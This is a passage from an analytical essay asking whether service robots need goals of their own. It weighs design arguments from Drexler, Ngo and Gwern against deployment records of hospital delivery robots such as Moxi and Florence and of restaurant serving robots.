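Their remedy is the purpose framework, a hierarchy of purposes, desires and goals. A purpose is what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into containers. A desire is the robot's internal representation of that purpose and is not tied to any particular place. A goal is a concrete state in one place that satisfies the desire, such as bananas in a basket in one kitchen or apples in a pot in another. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people. The robot acquires others, called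 missions, from its users. Robot and user are aligned if the same states satisfy both the robot's desire and the user's purpose. The robot still explores and finds its own goals, but it concentrates on those that serve a desire. Designers can also give safety strict priority over everything else.

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined robot that is rewarded for being near a smiling person and for charging when its battery is low. It visits people by day and by night, when they are asleep and don't smile. The user gives it the purpose of visiting people during the day, which adds a reward for daytime visits but doesn't discourage night visits. The user then adds a reward of 1 for charging at night and a penalty of 10 for visiting at night, so a robot that wakes somebody and then charges scores −9. The user may later find that the robot also needs a rule against charging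 by day.

The example is meant to show the framework's flexibility, but it also shows how much work the framework leaves to the user, who has to watch the robot, spot each unwanted habit and forbid it. Like the designers, the user can't foresee every such habit. A general purpose such as respecting residents' property would cover more cases, but the robot would then have to work out what counts as respect.

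Two tests suggest that giving a robot a purpose focuses its learning, at least on a tabletop. Cartoni and colleagues gave a simulated arm the purpose of learning to manipulate objects of one colour. It learned to handle those objects better than robots that explored freely, but did somewhat worse at unrelated tasks, the trade-off shown in the table above.

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) examines how a robot could get its purposes from ordinary speech. Language models question the user, break the purpose into missions and write a formula, called a drive, for each. The drive is zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it. For a red apple that belongs on the right half of a table, the drive is max(0, 0.5 − *x*), where *x* is the apple's position from left to right. The team tried 45 vague requests for three sorting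 and stacking tasks. Conversation with the user proved essential. It took an average of three rounds when the system had a picture of the intended result and 4.5 when it had only words, with a maximum of eleven. Six of the fifteen attempts to produce drives for stacking cylinders by size failed. Most failures came from descriptions that were still ambiguous. With valid drives, a robot took close to the minimum number of steps to put a cylinder in a box, or to press a button when the cylinder was out of reach.

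This remedy brings the position much closer to the opposing one. A person states what the robot is for, the robot asks questions until the person is satisfied, and then it does the job. The robot can still find goals that serve that purpose and practise them in advance. This is easier to defend than free exploration, but the robot chooses its goals only within limits that people have set.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

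In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case for systems that do bounded jobs. He discusses AI far more capable than any service robot, though one of his examples is "caring for a patient". According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, a service in Drexler's sense delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

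Drexler argues that people value an AI system for the scope, quality, reliability and accessibility of the services it provides. No single service needs every ability. Meeting new demands does require a general capacity to develop new abilities, but developers and their tools can provide it, so it doesn't have to be built into each product. A product can be very good at its job without learning while it works. Developers can also pool the experience of many machines and train them centrally, which spreads the cost. Drexler concludes that self-directed agents offer no compelling practical value, whatever their scientific interest.

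He accepts curiosity as a training method. He thinks that agents trained to explore can yield "bounded, human-like services", and that extracting skills from a trained system can be easier than learning them from experience. A developer could let courier B explore a simulated hospital for as long as necessary, then transfer its skills to courier A and sell courier A to the hospital. If this works, someone could accept every premise about unforeseen variation and still deny that the robot on the ward needs its own goals.

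Under this proposal, central training can't help a robot with something new until the next update arrives. If a care home fits a new kind of door, the robot needs a person in the meantime. Drexler also concedes that flexible action in the physical world carries special risks and that his approach doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that work divides as neatly as Drexler supposes. He argues that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts, such as writing an essay while keeping a whole theory in mind. Getting a resident up in the morning may be similar, since a good carer lifts, washes and chats while noticing that the resident is more confused than yesterday. Ngo adds that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to combine them in one system, ideally one that picks up new tasks quickly without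 retraining. He also expects pressure to remove people from the process once they no longer improve the result.

These are good arguments for breadth and fast learning. They are weaker as arguments for self-motivation, because nurses could still assign tasks to a broad system that learns quickly. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the view that bounded services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system exceeds humans at nearly everything. He and Drexler hardly disagree about the robots now on sale.

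The writer Gwern makes the economic case for autonomy in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives answers for people to act on, while an agent AI acts on its own. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast machinery for the rest can only double its speed. The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the machine improves.

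Hospital deliveries fit this pattern, since even a robot that crossed the building instantly would leave the loading, unloading and cleaning to staff. To save their time, a robot would have to do those jobs itself, which has little to do with curiosity. Gwern remarks that people want to be at their destination, not to get advice about the route. A self-driving car takes them there and still lets them choose the destination. The pressure is therefore for more execution autonomy, and perhaps more choice of means.

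Language models have since developed as Gwern expected. According to a comment on *AGI isn't just a technology*, somebody connected one model to a command line within weeks of its release in 2020, and such systems now write code, browse the web and make phone calls. They mostly do these things because a user has asked for something.

Gwern's other, more relevant argument is that a system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, and will therefore learn more from less data. Intrinsic motivation is a way of choosing what to practise, so this argument could favour some form of it if robots ever need to learn much of their work on site. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and both are common in hospitals and care homes.

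### What deployments would look like if the argument were right

Researchers can test this argument against the records of working robots. If service settings really vary without limit in ways that matter, failures should keep taking new forms, and interventions should level off well above zero however many updates the engineers send. If bounded tasks are enough, a few causes should account for most failures, and interventions should become rarer as engineers deal with those causes.

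The causes of the failures matter as much as their number. Apart from problems with hardware or access, the relevant failures would be those in which the robot lacked a skill it could have learned by exploring.

Another test of the argument is how robots cope with change. If the argument is right, a new ward, menu or resident will stop a fixed-task robot from working until somebody reprograms it, and owners will tire of this and stop using it, while robots that learn on the job will keep working. Human help will also become so frequent or so expensive that it cancels out the robot's savings.

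The most direct evidence would come from comparing two robots with the same body in the same building. One would set its own goals, within a purpose if necessary, and the other would have assigned tasks, a good fallback and regular updates. Cartoni and colleagues' simulation doesn't provide this evidence because it compared focused and unfocused exploration, without including a robot that simply trained for the assigned tasks.

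Another prediction is that few robots will feed, wash or dress people. This is probably correct, but it is of little use as a test because clumsy robot hands, safety rules and high prices would have the same effect.

Selection bias limits what any of these records can prove. Until recently, narrow robots were the only kind that anyone could build well enough to sell. Stefik observes that successful robot companies look for niches with low technical risk, and that the need for regulatory approval pushes them towards simpler devices. Most of the jobs that robots do today were therefore chosen because a narrow robot could do them, so success in those jobs cannot show that broader abilities are unnecessary.

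Even one hospital cart that paid for itself without self-motivation refutes the strongest version of the claim, that every useful service robot needs it. The weaker claim, that robots like the cart can't do most of the valuable work in a care home, could still be true.

The same problem makes self-motivated robots hard to criticize. They have mostly stayed in laboratories, so there is no record of how often one would search a resident's bag. Their absence from the wards isn't evidence against them either, since they may just be immature. Stefik quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's rule that a technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time.

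Some evidence is less affected by the selection problem. When a robot fails at a job that a company chose for its simplicity, the failure is informative because the choice was meant to prevent it. Jobs that companies tried and gave up are also informative, provided that the companies recorded why. Buyers' choices will become informative too as broader robots come on the market. If a hospital bought a cart when it could have had a broader robot at a similar price and reliability, the purchase would be the first good evidence that it didn't need the breadth.

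## Task scope: hospital delivery robots

Robot companies chose hospital delivery because it looked simple, so failures there are good evidence of what narrow robots lack. Much of the recent evidence concerns Moxi, a robot about five feet tall with one arm and three locking drawers. Diligent Robotics, of Austin, Texas, makes Moxi and charges American hospitals a recurring fee to use it. One hospital system gave up its robots, and the nurses' union printed an obituary for them, while a children's hospital elsewhere has enlarged its fleet.

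A robot's task scope covers the jobs, places, objects and conditions it is meant to handle. It is separate from execution autonomy. A cart that gets stuck in a corridor has failed at its job, but one that can't find a catheter in a cupboard has not, because it wasn't built for that.

### How people narrow an errand

A nurse can ask a colleague to hurry some insulin to Anna, who is somewhere on the third floor, but the delivery robot Moxi can't do the errand until people simplify it. The fullest account of how they do this is *Charting Nurse-led Innovation* (2025), in which ChristianaCare, a Delaware hospital system, describes more than three years of using up to three of the robots. Its Newark hospital has nine floors, more than 2,000 doors and 43 elevator bays.

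The robots' job was to move items from one listed point to another. Staff found each item, put it in a drawer and took it out at the other end. The robot used its arm to press wall plates that opened doors and to wave. It had a preloaded map and a menu of more than 80 destinations, and it usually stopped near the nurses' station. Items had to fit in the drawers, and this was one of two criteria for choosing which departments got robots next. The team found that the robots did best with deliveries that were not urgent. When ChristianaCare linked them to the elevators in 2024, they rode alone only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m.

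Other hospitals limit the delivery task differently. The Chinese infusion robot in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* follows preprogrammed routes to the departments staff select on its screen and has 75 litres of space for each department.

Moxi did a wider range of jobs at first. *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020) describes pilots on one ward in each of three Texas hospitals, where the robot assembled supply kits, left clean linen outside patients' rooms, took away the dirty bags and restocked the supply room. People did a lot of work to make this possible. In Galveston, they mapped every step, standardised how linen and supplies moved around the ward, and put hooks on the doors for the linen. In Houston, someone built boxes that the robot's arm could open. In Dallas, charge nurses designed two forms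 listing what each patient would need, and the company's engineers used them to program the robot on every shift. The robot could do so many jobs in these pilots partly because engineers were there to reprogram it.

Giving a robot only part of an errand makes its task easier but leaves the rest to staff. At ChristianaCare, the robot took insulin from the pharmacy to a central drop-off point rather than to the nurse who needed it. Nurses then had to look for it or call the pharmacy, which the hospital concedes may have cancelled out the time saved. To borrow supplies from the next ward, a nurse used to walk over and take what she needed, which took about three minutes. With the robot, she had to phone a colleague, who stopped work, called the robot, waited for it, loaded it and sent it off. ChristianaCare estimates that this could take fifteen minutes.

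### What Moxi's totals mean

Nearly 100 Moxi robots in more than 25 hospitals had completed over 1.25 million tasks by the maker's count, according to the Nurse.org article *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. That is about 12,500 tasks per robot. Moxi is therefore a product in regular use, even if this count, like other manufacturers' totals, doesn't include how much people helped the robots.

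Children's Hospital Los Angeles is the best example in Moxi's favour. In The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the hospital's innovation chief, Omkar Kulkarni, credits the robots with making more than 40,000 deliveries and saving staff over 16,000 hours of work. The hospital went from two robots to three, and use grew by more than 10% in the second quarter of 2026. Kulkarni's comments appeared in the publicity for a new model, but the decision to expand is better evidence than the number of deliveries, because a hospital that adds a robot after trying two presumably finds them useful.

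The claimed hours saved are harder to believe. They come to 24 minutes per delivery, which may be how long the robot took rather than how long a person would have. ChristianaCare made a similar claim early on. According to the American Nurses Association's *Nurse Innovator Spotlight*, its robots made nearly 10,000 deliveries between April and November 2022 and saved staff nearly 5,000 hours, or about half an hour per delivery. But two full-time helpers accompanied the two robots and must have worked well over 2,000 hours in those months. ChristianaCare later admitted it had not measured how long the errands took before the robots came, so nobody can calculate how much time they saved.

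ChristianaCare's final totals were 48,600 deliveries, 8,300 miles and 32,100 hours of operation. The robots therefore averaged about a quarter of a mile an hour, so they must have spent most of that time standing still, whether at a door, at an elevator, or waiting for somebody to load them. An average delivery took 38 minutes.

*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot in which Moxi delivered medicines four times as fast as before. The "before" figure came from staff anecdotes, so the comparison has the same weakness.

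The claim that Moxi gives nurses more time with patients usually comes from Tietze and McBride's study of Texas pilots for the American Nurses Association. AONL (2022), an organisation of American nurse leaders, reported that finding to its members, along with improved productivity. Nurses told Tietze and McBride that they liked having water at every bedside and flushes for the drips in every room, and most of those who gained time spent it teaching patients and preparing them to go home. In Houston the robot compared the fall-risk sign on each door with the patient's record, and the hospital reported that every sign was correct within 45 minutes of a change.

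These trials were short and took place on wards of 16 to 21 beds, in hospitals chosen partly because they were near the company, which took part in the study. The staff's comments were also less favourable than the summary suggests. Tietze and McBride grouped 119 comments into 33 themes. Based on their percentages, 15 themes were positive, 16 were neutral or negative, and two were mixed. Only one was about newly found time. Still, the pilots show that the robot could do a dozen small jobs when engineers and nurses prepared them carefully.

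ChristianaCare's account is more persuasive because it reports results that differed from what the hospital had hoped for. The American Nurses Association's *CONCERN Implementation Toolkit* describes the original plan to work with more than 400 nurses on 11 wards and use artificial intelligence to detect when they needed something. In practice, the pharmacy, the equipment room and the radiology department sent most of the deliveries, and nurses mainly received them. Pharmacy technicians benefited most because they no longer had to leave the pharmacy to deliver medicines that can't travel in the hospital's pneumatic tubes. The robots were also useful for carrying medical records at night and bringing heating pads, neither of which is a nurse's job.

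ChristianaCare planned for six robots but stopped at three. When the grant ran out, it kept two, mainly to carry equipment and patients' take-home medicines. Nurses are no longer the priority users. The hospital's decision to keep robots that only carry things between listed points refutes the strongest claim about self-motivation. The result is still disappointing for a project intended to relieve nurses.

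### Why MultiCare gave its robots up

MultiCare, a system of 13 hospitals in Washington State, introduced Moxi in 2023 and had up to 14 of the robots. Good Samaritan Hospital stopped using them in July 2024, and Tacoma General followed in August 2025. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan, said the robot often lost its way in the corridors, called for help at elevator buttons and moved back and forth between elevator doors because it couldn't determine which one to take. It went round in circles if something blocked its charging place, and eventually a person had to walk with it.

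Lapkin and her colleagues did not trust the robot with blood samples because they might have reached the laboratory too late to be used. At Tacoma General, the robot got into an elevator after a nurse and trapped her in the corner until it reached its floor. Both hospitals already had pneumatic tubes. One nurse said they used the robot to send candy to other floors more than for anything else.

The nurses had reasons to dislike the robot apart from its performance. It arrived during contract negotiations, when they were asking for extra staff so that they could take breaks. *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* (Nodell, 2026), an obituary for the robot written for the nurses' union, ends with a demand for safe staffing. The complaints are still credible because ChristianaCare, which was proud of its project, describes the same trouble with elevators and the same need for people to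 accompany the robot. MultiCare's managers also told staff that use of the robots "was not extensive", and a spokesman said the cost didn't match how much they were used.

Andrea Thomaz, who runs Diligent Robotics, replied to Proof News that MultiCare was an early partner that helped the company "refine elevator integration", and that Diligent's engineers stayed on site to fix problems as they appeared. She said the tubes carry small, urgent items between fixed points, while Moxi takes bulkier loads and makes several stops. This is a fair answer about the robot's purpose, but it doesn't explain why nurses with both systems found so little for the robot to carry. Thomaz also acknowledged in The Robot Report that the first model "often had to move conservatively" among people. Moxi 2.0, which learns from the whole fleet's experience, is supposed to be quicker.

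Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they still used it, and five said yes. The other nine didn't answer, and may or may not have dropped the robot. Stephanie Jesso, an engineer at Binghamton University, found 19 people on Reddit who had worked with Moxi, and all of them disliked it. People seldom go online to praise a delivery robot, so these comments are weak evidence of what hospital staff generally think.

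The published accounts aren't detailed enough to show why Los Angeles expanded its fleet and MultiCare abandoned one, but the buildings and the mix of deliveries are likely reasons. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that many hospitals are a patchwork of buildings connected by long hallways, elevators and stairs, which makes a robot's work harder. Kulkarni mentions the Los Angeles pharmacy team among those who appreciate the robots, and ChristianaCare also found the clearest benefit in the pharmacy.

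### One robot on two kinds of ward

Researchers noticed long before Moxi that a robot's success depends on where it works. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) observed a delivery robot in one hospital and found "dramatic differences" between the medical and post-natal wards. According to Bakadesuyo's blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, the robot was Aethon's TUG, and one worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy", while people in oncology found it extremely annoying.

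Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the difference to how work was organised on each ward. Oncology staff dealt with emergencies and often had to stop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. The robot came at fixed hours and needed somebody to load its linen, so if nobody was there, the linen wasn't moved. On the post-natal ward, emergencies were rarer and a member of the maintenance staff was always around to load it. Mutlu and Forlizzi add that the medical wards had more traffic and clutter in the robot's path, so it broke down more. Staff there also tolerated few interruptions and felt that the robot took more effort than it saved.

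The robot's skills and goals were the same on both kinds of ward. A better robot might have found its way through the clutter and waited for a quiet moment before announcing itself, but the oncology ward would still have needed someone to load the linen. After fieldwork in three Danish hospitals, Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) similarly found in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* that expectations of the robots were unrealistic and that staff ended up with more work. She recommends assigning clear responsibility for the robots and providing suitable buildings and dedicated support staff.

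The best recent evidence for the opposing view comes from Georgadarellis and colleagues, who spent 53 hours over 16 sessions watching nurses in four kinds of unit at a large New England hospital. They identified 78 barriers to robots and other technology and grouped them into 20 themes. A patient asked for a walking frame to get to the toilet, then wanted a wheelchair halfway there. A nurse searched a supply closet for a small valve for five to ten minutes and never found it. Staff used different names for the same equipment, and the supply room labels showed only codes. One department spent $23,000 tethering cables so that nobody could take them, and within about two weeks staff had cut many of them with surgical shears.

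This is close to the unlimited variation that the case for self-motivated robots assumes, and engineers would be unlikely to predict the shears. But the team saw few robots at work, so most of the difficulties on the list are ones a robot would face if it tried to do nurses' work. Georgadarellis and colleagues conclude that robots are currently best suited to "auxiliary and background roles". Their study therefore supports the narrower claim that a robot with a nurse's range of tasks would have to cope with far more variety than Moxi does.

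### Florence, a robot at the bedside

*An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Florence, a robot that did some of those tasks on a general ward at Alexandra Hospital in Singapore between October 2021 and July 2022. Florence drove to a patient's bed, recognised the patient's face, and then delivered medicine, delivered small items such as refreshments, or measured temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen using a finger sensor called an oximeter on an extending platform. Research assistants sent the robot off each time. Sixty-seven patients took part, and the team analysed 390 videos.

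The robot's deliveries to patients went well, but its measurements ran into problems. The oximeter could not fit the finger for 60% of patients, because they positioned the finger wrongly or had difficulty leaning forward to reach the device. When the robot stopped too far from the bed, patients visibly strained. The robot also showed a pain scale on its screen for patients to answer aloud, but 40% of them took the picture for a touchscreen, and half had to give their score at least twice. In the survey afterwards, half reported long waits because the robot had made navigation errors or failed to detect a face.

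Despite the difficulties, 80% of patients had a positive experience with the robot, and 83% were confident that it could do its tasks well. Many blamed themselves for the problems. Ratings like these show that patients will tolerate a robot, but they are a poor guide to whether it works.

Eleven nurses discussed the robot in focus groups and were more critical. To send an item, a nurse had to fetch it, load it into the compartment and start the robot from a dashboard, and the nurses thought it was simpler to take the item to the patient themselves. They gave no timings, but their argument is convincing on a ward where the bed is a short walk away. Giving medicine was also a problem, because the robot couldn't check that a patient had swallowed it and one nurse estimated that 80% of people need help taking it. When another nurse tested the robot by stepping in front of it, it braked so suddenly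 that it tipped a little.

Lim and colleagues recruited only English speakers without physical or cognitive impairments and briefed them beforehand. Patients on a general ward are usually older and frailer, so the results would probably have been worse with them. One nurse manager proposed keeping the robot in a single cubicle reserved for younger, English-speaking patients who could walk, which would limit both where the robot works and whom it serves.

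Above all, the nurses wanted Florence to do a fixed round, going from bed to bed by itself, taking measurements, entering them in the records and flagging anything unusual. This would require much more execution autonomy than Florence had, but it would not require the robot to choose its own goals.

### The failures by cause

The table sorts the failures from all these hospitals under five causes. A failure belongs under "missing skill" if the robot was in the right place, with people ready for it, and still couldn't do what the job needed. It belongs under "missing goal" if the robot could have done something useful but none of its goals called for it.

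| Cause | What went wrong | Would more learning have helped? | Would goals of its own have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Getting lost; circling when the charger was blocked; stalling in crowded or cluttered hallways; navigation errors on the way to a bed | Mostly yes | Only as a way of practising |
| Building | Elevators that needed an escort; manual doors; doors that closed too soon | Partly | Only as a way of practising |
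| Workflow | Nobody free to load or unload; extra steps for borrowing; deliveries that nurses couldn't find; unfamiliar destination names; wasted linen; a call button that nurses hardly pressed; a tube system that did the same job | Rarely | No |
| Missing skill | Undetected faces; unregistered pain scores; an oximeter out of reach; no check that patients took their medicine; sudden braking; a nurse trapped in an elevator; interruptions at bad moments | Yes for perception and manners, less for reach | Only as a way of practising |
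| Missing goal | Passing a patient in trouble; offering no help unless sent | Partly | Perhaps, though a standing order might do |

The table lists kinds of failure, not how often each occurred. Elevators alone may account for most of the times a person had to step in. Slowness discouraged nurses from using the robots for anything urgent, but it has no row because it had several causes, including cautious driving, waits at doors and elevators, and loading delays.

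The case for learning is strongest in navigation. A robot that remembered which hallways fill up after lunch would get stuck less often, and one that had found its charger blocked a few times could learn to wait nearby. Engineers can teach a robot these things without giving it a drive to explore. ChristianaCare's robots spent weeks on supervised practice runs before they started work, and people decided where the robots went.

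ChristianaCare connected its Moxi robots to the elevators' control system, which let them ride alone during off-peak hours. A curiosity-driven Moxi might well have chosen to practise using the elevators, since it had so much room to improve, and it might have become good at it, but it would have been in the way of people moving patients. The project started with one full-time helper for each robot. By its later stage, one helper looked after three robots, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. Some doors closed too early, so staff walked the entire campus to find them, then adjusted the timers and refitted badge readers. A few causes produced many of the stoppages, and engineers could deal with them one at a time, as the case for bounded tasks predicts.

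Small hardware changes, such as smaller drawers and new battery routines, disrupted deliveries that had been working. Even with the elevator connection, helpers still handled the busy daytime hours, so the hardest part of the problem, sharing a full elevator with people in a hurry, remained. A robot would have to learn some of this from experience.

The robot could have done little about most of the workflow failures. In Texas, unused linen became an expense when the robot left it inside a room, and the remedy was to leave linen outside. At ChristianaCare, 54% of pickups took more than 30 minutes while the inpatient pharmacy was a main user. The hospital kept the same robots but took the pharmacy out of their routine, which cut this share to 18%, although the average time hardly changed.

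Many workflow failures happen because the robot lacks a skill. If Moxi could take a bag of fluid off a shelf, nobody on the next ward would have to stop work to load it, and if it could recognise Anna, her insulin would not sit at the nurses' station. This is the main drawback of a narrow scope in these hospitals. ChristianaCare's nurses wanted a robot that would fetch things quickly from other wards, but got one that brought equipment from a central store. A robot that could do what they asked would need much better hands and vision, and would probably have to learn a great deal to use them.

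A hospital delivery robot may not need to invent its own goals. Nurses at ChristianaCare were able to list what they wanted one to do, although defenders of self-motivation say that nobody can list such a robot's tasks in advance. The nurses wanted it to fetch IV bags and tubing, catheters, wound dressings, linen, slings and food from the pantry, and to help them find doctors and turn off lights. The difficulty is doing these tasks reliably in a crowded building, and a robot could practise them because somebody told it to.

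Few of the reported failures come from a missing goal. The most serious is Koppel's observation that a nurse walking down a hallway may see a patient struggling, hear someone gasp or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor. A robot that carries a box past a gasping patient has done everything it was asked to do, but the hospital has lost the help a nurse might have given. Curiosity would not help much here. A robot rewarded for novelty might stop and look at the patient, but that reward would not make it call for help. A hospital could order its robots to alert a nurse whenever they detect someone in distress, but the robots would then need the difficult skill of recognising distress.

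The other missing goal came from a nurse who wanted Florence to go up to patients and ask whether they needed a hot drink or another blanket. This is initiative, meaning action nobody requested at that moment, and a programmer can supply it with a rule. ChristianaCare tried a version of this in 2024. When a doctor ordered a pump for pain relief, the order automatically sent a robot with the pump, often before the nurse had opened the patient's chart. The system worked as intended, but the nurses thought the robot took too long to bring equipment that patients needed soon, and preferred to fetch it themselves.

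## Redesigning the job and the place: restaurant and hotel robots

Restaurant robots that carry plates can do less than Moxi. They have no arm, can't open a door and usually work in one room. Makers have still sold tens of thousands of them, because restaurant owners changed the work and the room so that a machine this simple was enough. Hospitals similarly gave Moxi only part of an errand, but many restaurants have gone further and also changed how guests order, where they sit and who puts the food on the table.

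### A run to the table

Like a hospital robot, a tray carrier needs a map before its first run. Retail Brew (2023) describes how an American seller sets up the BellaBot, a tray carrier from China's Pudu Robotics. The seller programs in every wall and table, then adds maps for other possible table layouts. If staff push two tables together for a party, somebody can choose a different map, so the robot doesn't have to work out the new layout itself.

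Someone in the kitchen puts the dishes on the robot's shelves and enters the table number. The robot drives to the table, steering around people and chairs, and announces its arrival. The guests or a server take the dishes, and the robot goes back. At an inn described in Kanagawa Prefecture's *移動作業型ロボットの導入がもたらす効果*, the cooks enter the table number on a tablet. Previously, a member of staff had to load a trolley, check where it was going and leave their post to push it there.

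People load and unload the robot so that it never has to grasp anything. Lifting a full bowl of soup off a tray and setting it down among the glasses would take a good arm, a good hand and good vision.

The robot also doesn't need a waiter's ability to remember who ordered what or see whether the guests have finished their starters. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024) describes an experiment on whether a robot waiter can use displays and movement to show a group which of several similar-looking cups of coffee belongs to whom. Most restaurants don't need to solve this problem, since guests generally know what they ordered.

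Robot waiters can't take orders (Durbin, 2023, *Restaurants say they can’t hire enough servers due to the labor shortage*). Cho (2026) interviewed restaurant owners, servers and robot makers for the Korea Labor Institute, and reports in *외식업의 서비스 로봇 도입과 일터의 변화* that restaurants that want to save on staff often put a tablet on each table instead. This can reduce sales, because a server who takes an order can also recommend a bottle to go with it. Some cafés keep the conversation by having people talk to customers remotely through the robots.

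When researchers left these skills in the robot's job, human operators had to supply them. In *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues had a robot offer water and tell jokes to people in a university canteen and a concert hall lobby. Two operators controlled it out of sight from a balcony, one driving it and the other choosing what it said. The same paper describes a German project that first used Care-O-bot 3, a general-purpose robot, to serve drinks. To get closer to a product, the engineers had to design a new robot just for that job. The new robot could find its own way to a person, but two operators still ran it during a week's test in a care home.

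A tray carrier has high execution autonomy partly because its task ends at the edge of the table. If its task were serving a meal, the same robot would need help at the start and end of every run. Its success rate is therefore a poor basis for comparing it with a robot that has to put the plates down.

### Fitting the room to the robot

The robot's remaining job is driving, and restaurants can make that easier too. Cho found that some owners remove tables because a robot can't get through a packed room. They lose sales and have to judge whether savings on wages will make up for it. Uneven floors and floor seating make it hard to use a robot at all. Ordering tablets need constant power, and the robot may not get over a cable on the floor, so owners have to pay for electrical work. A new restaurant can plan for all this cheaply, but an old one may need refitting.

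After an early trial at a Japanese steak restaurant, the kitchen-equipment company Nichiwa Denki concluded in *自動搬送ロボットの導入による、作業の効率化と省人化への取り組み* that a carrying robot needs aisles at least 1.2 metres wide in guest areas and one metre wide in staff areas. Its route also has to be simple, free of clutter and separate from the paths that staff and guests take.

Official policy in Japan now encourages such changes. The Japanese agriculture and health ministries' *省力化投資促進プラン* (2025) grades restaurants on their progress in saving labour, and ranks a restaurant that alters its layout to suit a serving robot above one that only buys the robot. In one example, a ramen shop replaced all its floor seating with tables so that the robot could get round, and customer turnover then rose. The ministries credit the robot, but they also note that older people and children find the tables easier to use, so the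 refit may have helped by itself. For larger buildings, a booklet from METI, Japan's economy ministry, presents shared standards for connecting robots to elevators and security doors, so that each hotel doesn't have to work out its own connections.

The menu also affects whether a robot suits a restaurant. The first Korean restaurants to buy robots mostly sold single dishes such as pizza, pasta or Chinese food. A traditional Korean meal comes with many side dishes, and guests would have to move each one from the robot to the table. One owner Cho interviewed uses a robot in his pizza and pasta restaurant but won't have one in his beef-rib soup restaurant, because compensation for a single scalded customer could exceed what he saved on wages. He prefers a cart that a server pushes. Some expensive restaurants let the robot carry food only as far as a set point, where a server takes over and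 lays the table.

With changes like these, a restaurant owner can remove much of the variation a robot would otherwise have to handle, perhaps for less than a more capable robot would cost. But many owners can't or won't rebuild, and even a suitable room changes during the evening. Servers and owners told Cho that they use the robots less at busy times, when customers fill the aisles and help would be most valuable.

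### How widely restaurants use them

The main makers are Pudu and Keenon in China and Bear Robotics in California. Durbin reported in April 2023 that Pudu had deployed more than 56,000 robots worldwide and that Pizza Hut had robot servers in 1,000 of its Chinese restaurants.

Skylark, a Japanese restaurant group, adopted serving robots fastest. It had about 180 robots in 150 restaurants in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2,100 restaurants in 2022, according to Hosoda's *飲食店における配膳ロボットの有効性と課題* (2023). This expansion is good evidence that the robots were useful in the first 150 restaurants, since a company doesn't usually buy 2,800 more of a machine that failed. Chains have an advantage over independent owners because they can work out a suitable layout once and copy it.

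Independent restaurants are much less keen. The Asia Business Daily's *The Era of 10,000 Domestic Serving Robots Opens This Year* put the number of serving robots in South Korea at about 5,000 in 2023. Yet *「2023년 외식업체 경영실태조사」 주요 결과 및 시사점*, by Park, Choi and Kim, reports that only 0.2% of the 3,077 restaurants in that year's official survey had a robot of any kind. That is about six restaurants, so the percentage is rough, but robots were clearly rare. Of the owners without one, 34.3% said their work didn't call for a robot, and 23% said their premises were unsuitable.

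Deployed robots may also spend most of the day idle. RobotLAB's *Kura Sushi Integrates KettyBot to Elevate Service and Scale Smarter*, a seller's account from early 2026, lists 116 robots that bring drinks to tables in an American sushi chain. They complete about 21,000 tasks and work 4,000 hours a month in total, so each robot does about six tasks a day and works for little more than an hour. RobotLAB values the labour at $590,000 a year, or about $5,100 per robot. At that rate, a robot priced at $16,000, like a BellaBot, would take just over three years to pay for itself, even without repairs.

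### Effects on staff and sales

Owners' estimates are often far more favourable. Li Zhai, who runs a noodle restaurant in Michigan, told Durbin that with three robots he needed three people to do work that used to take five or six. By his figures for wages and prices, the savings would have covered the robots' cost in under five months. By contrast, a Philadelphia owner with a BellaBot told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that he had cut no staff and that his staffing was at 130% of its pre-pandemic level. Neither account shows what would have happened without the robots. Zhai had been struggling to hire, and the Philadelphia restaurant may have been busier.

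Survey results are more modest. In *外食サービス産業における技術普及と雇用の変化*, Noh (2023) surveyed 34 Korean restaurant businesses, nearly all of which used robots. The number of employees stayed the same in 26 businesses (78.8%), fell in three (9.1%) and rose in four (12.1%). Owners estimated that one robot replaced between half and four-fifths of a worker, and all of them described its work as simpler and more repetitive than an employee's. A third reported higher productivity and 12.1% reported lower. The sample is small, and the owners were judging their own purchases.

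The servers in Cho's interviews also estimated that a robot does about half a person's work. One owner in that study used one server, six robots and a tablet on every table in a dining room that would normally need six servers. He said this saved him about 12 million won a month on a wage bill of 19 million. At half a person each, the robots would replace only three of the five servers he did without. The tablets probably account for much of the difference.

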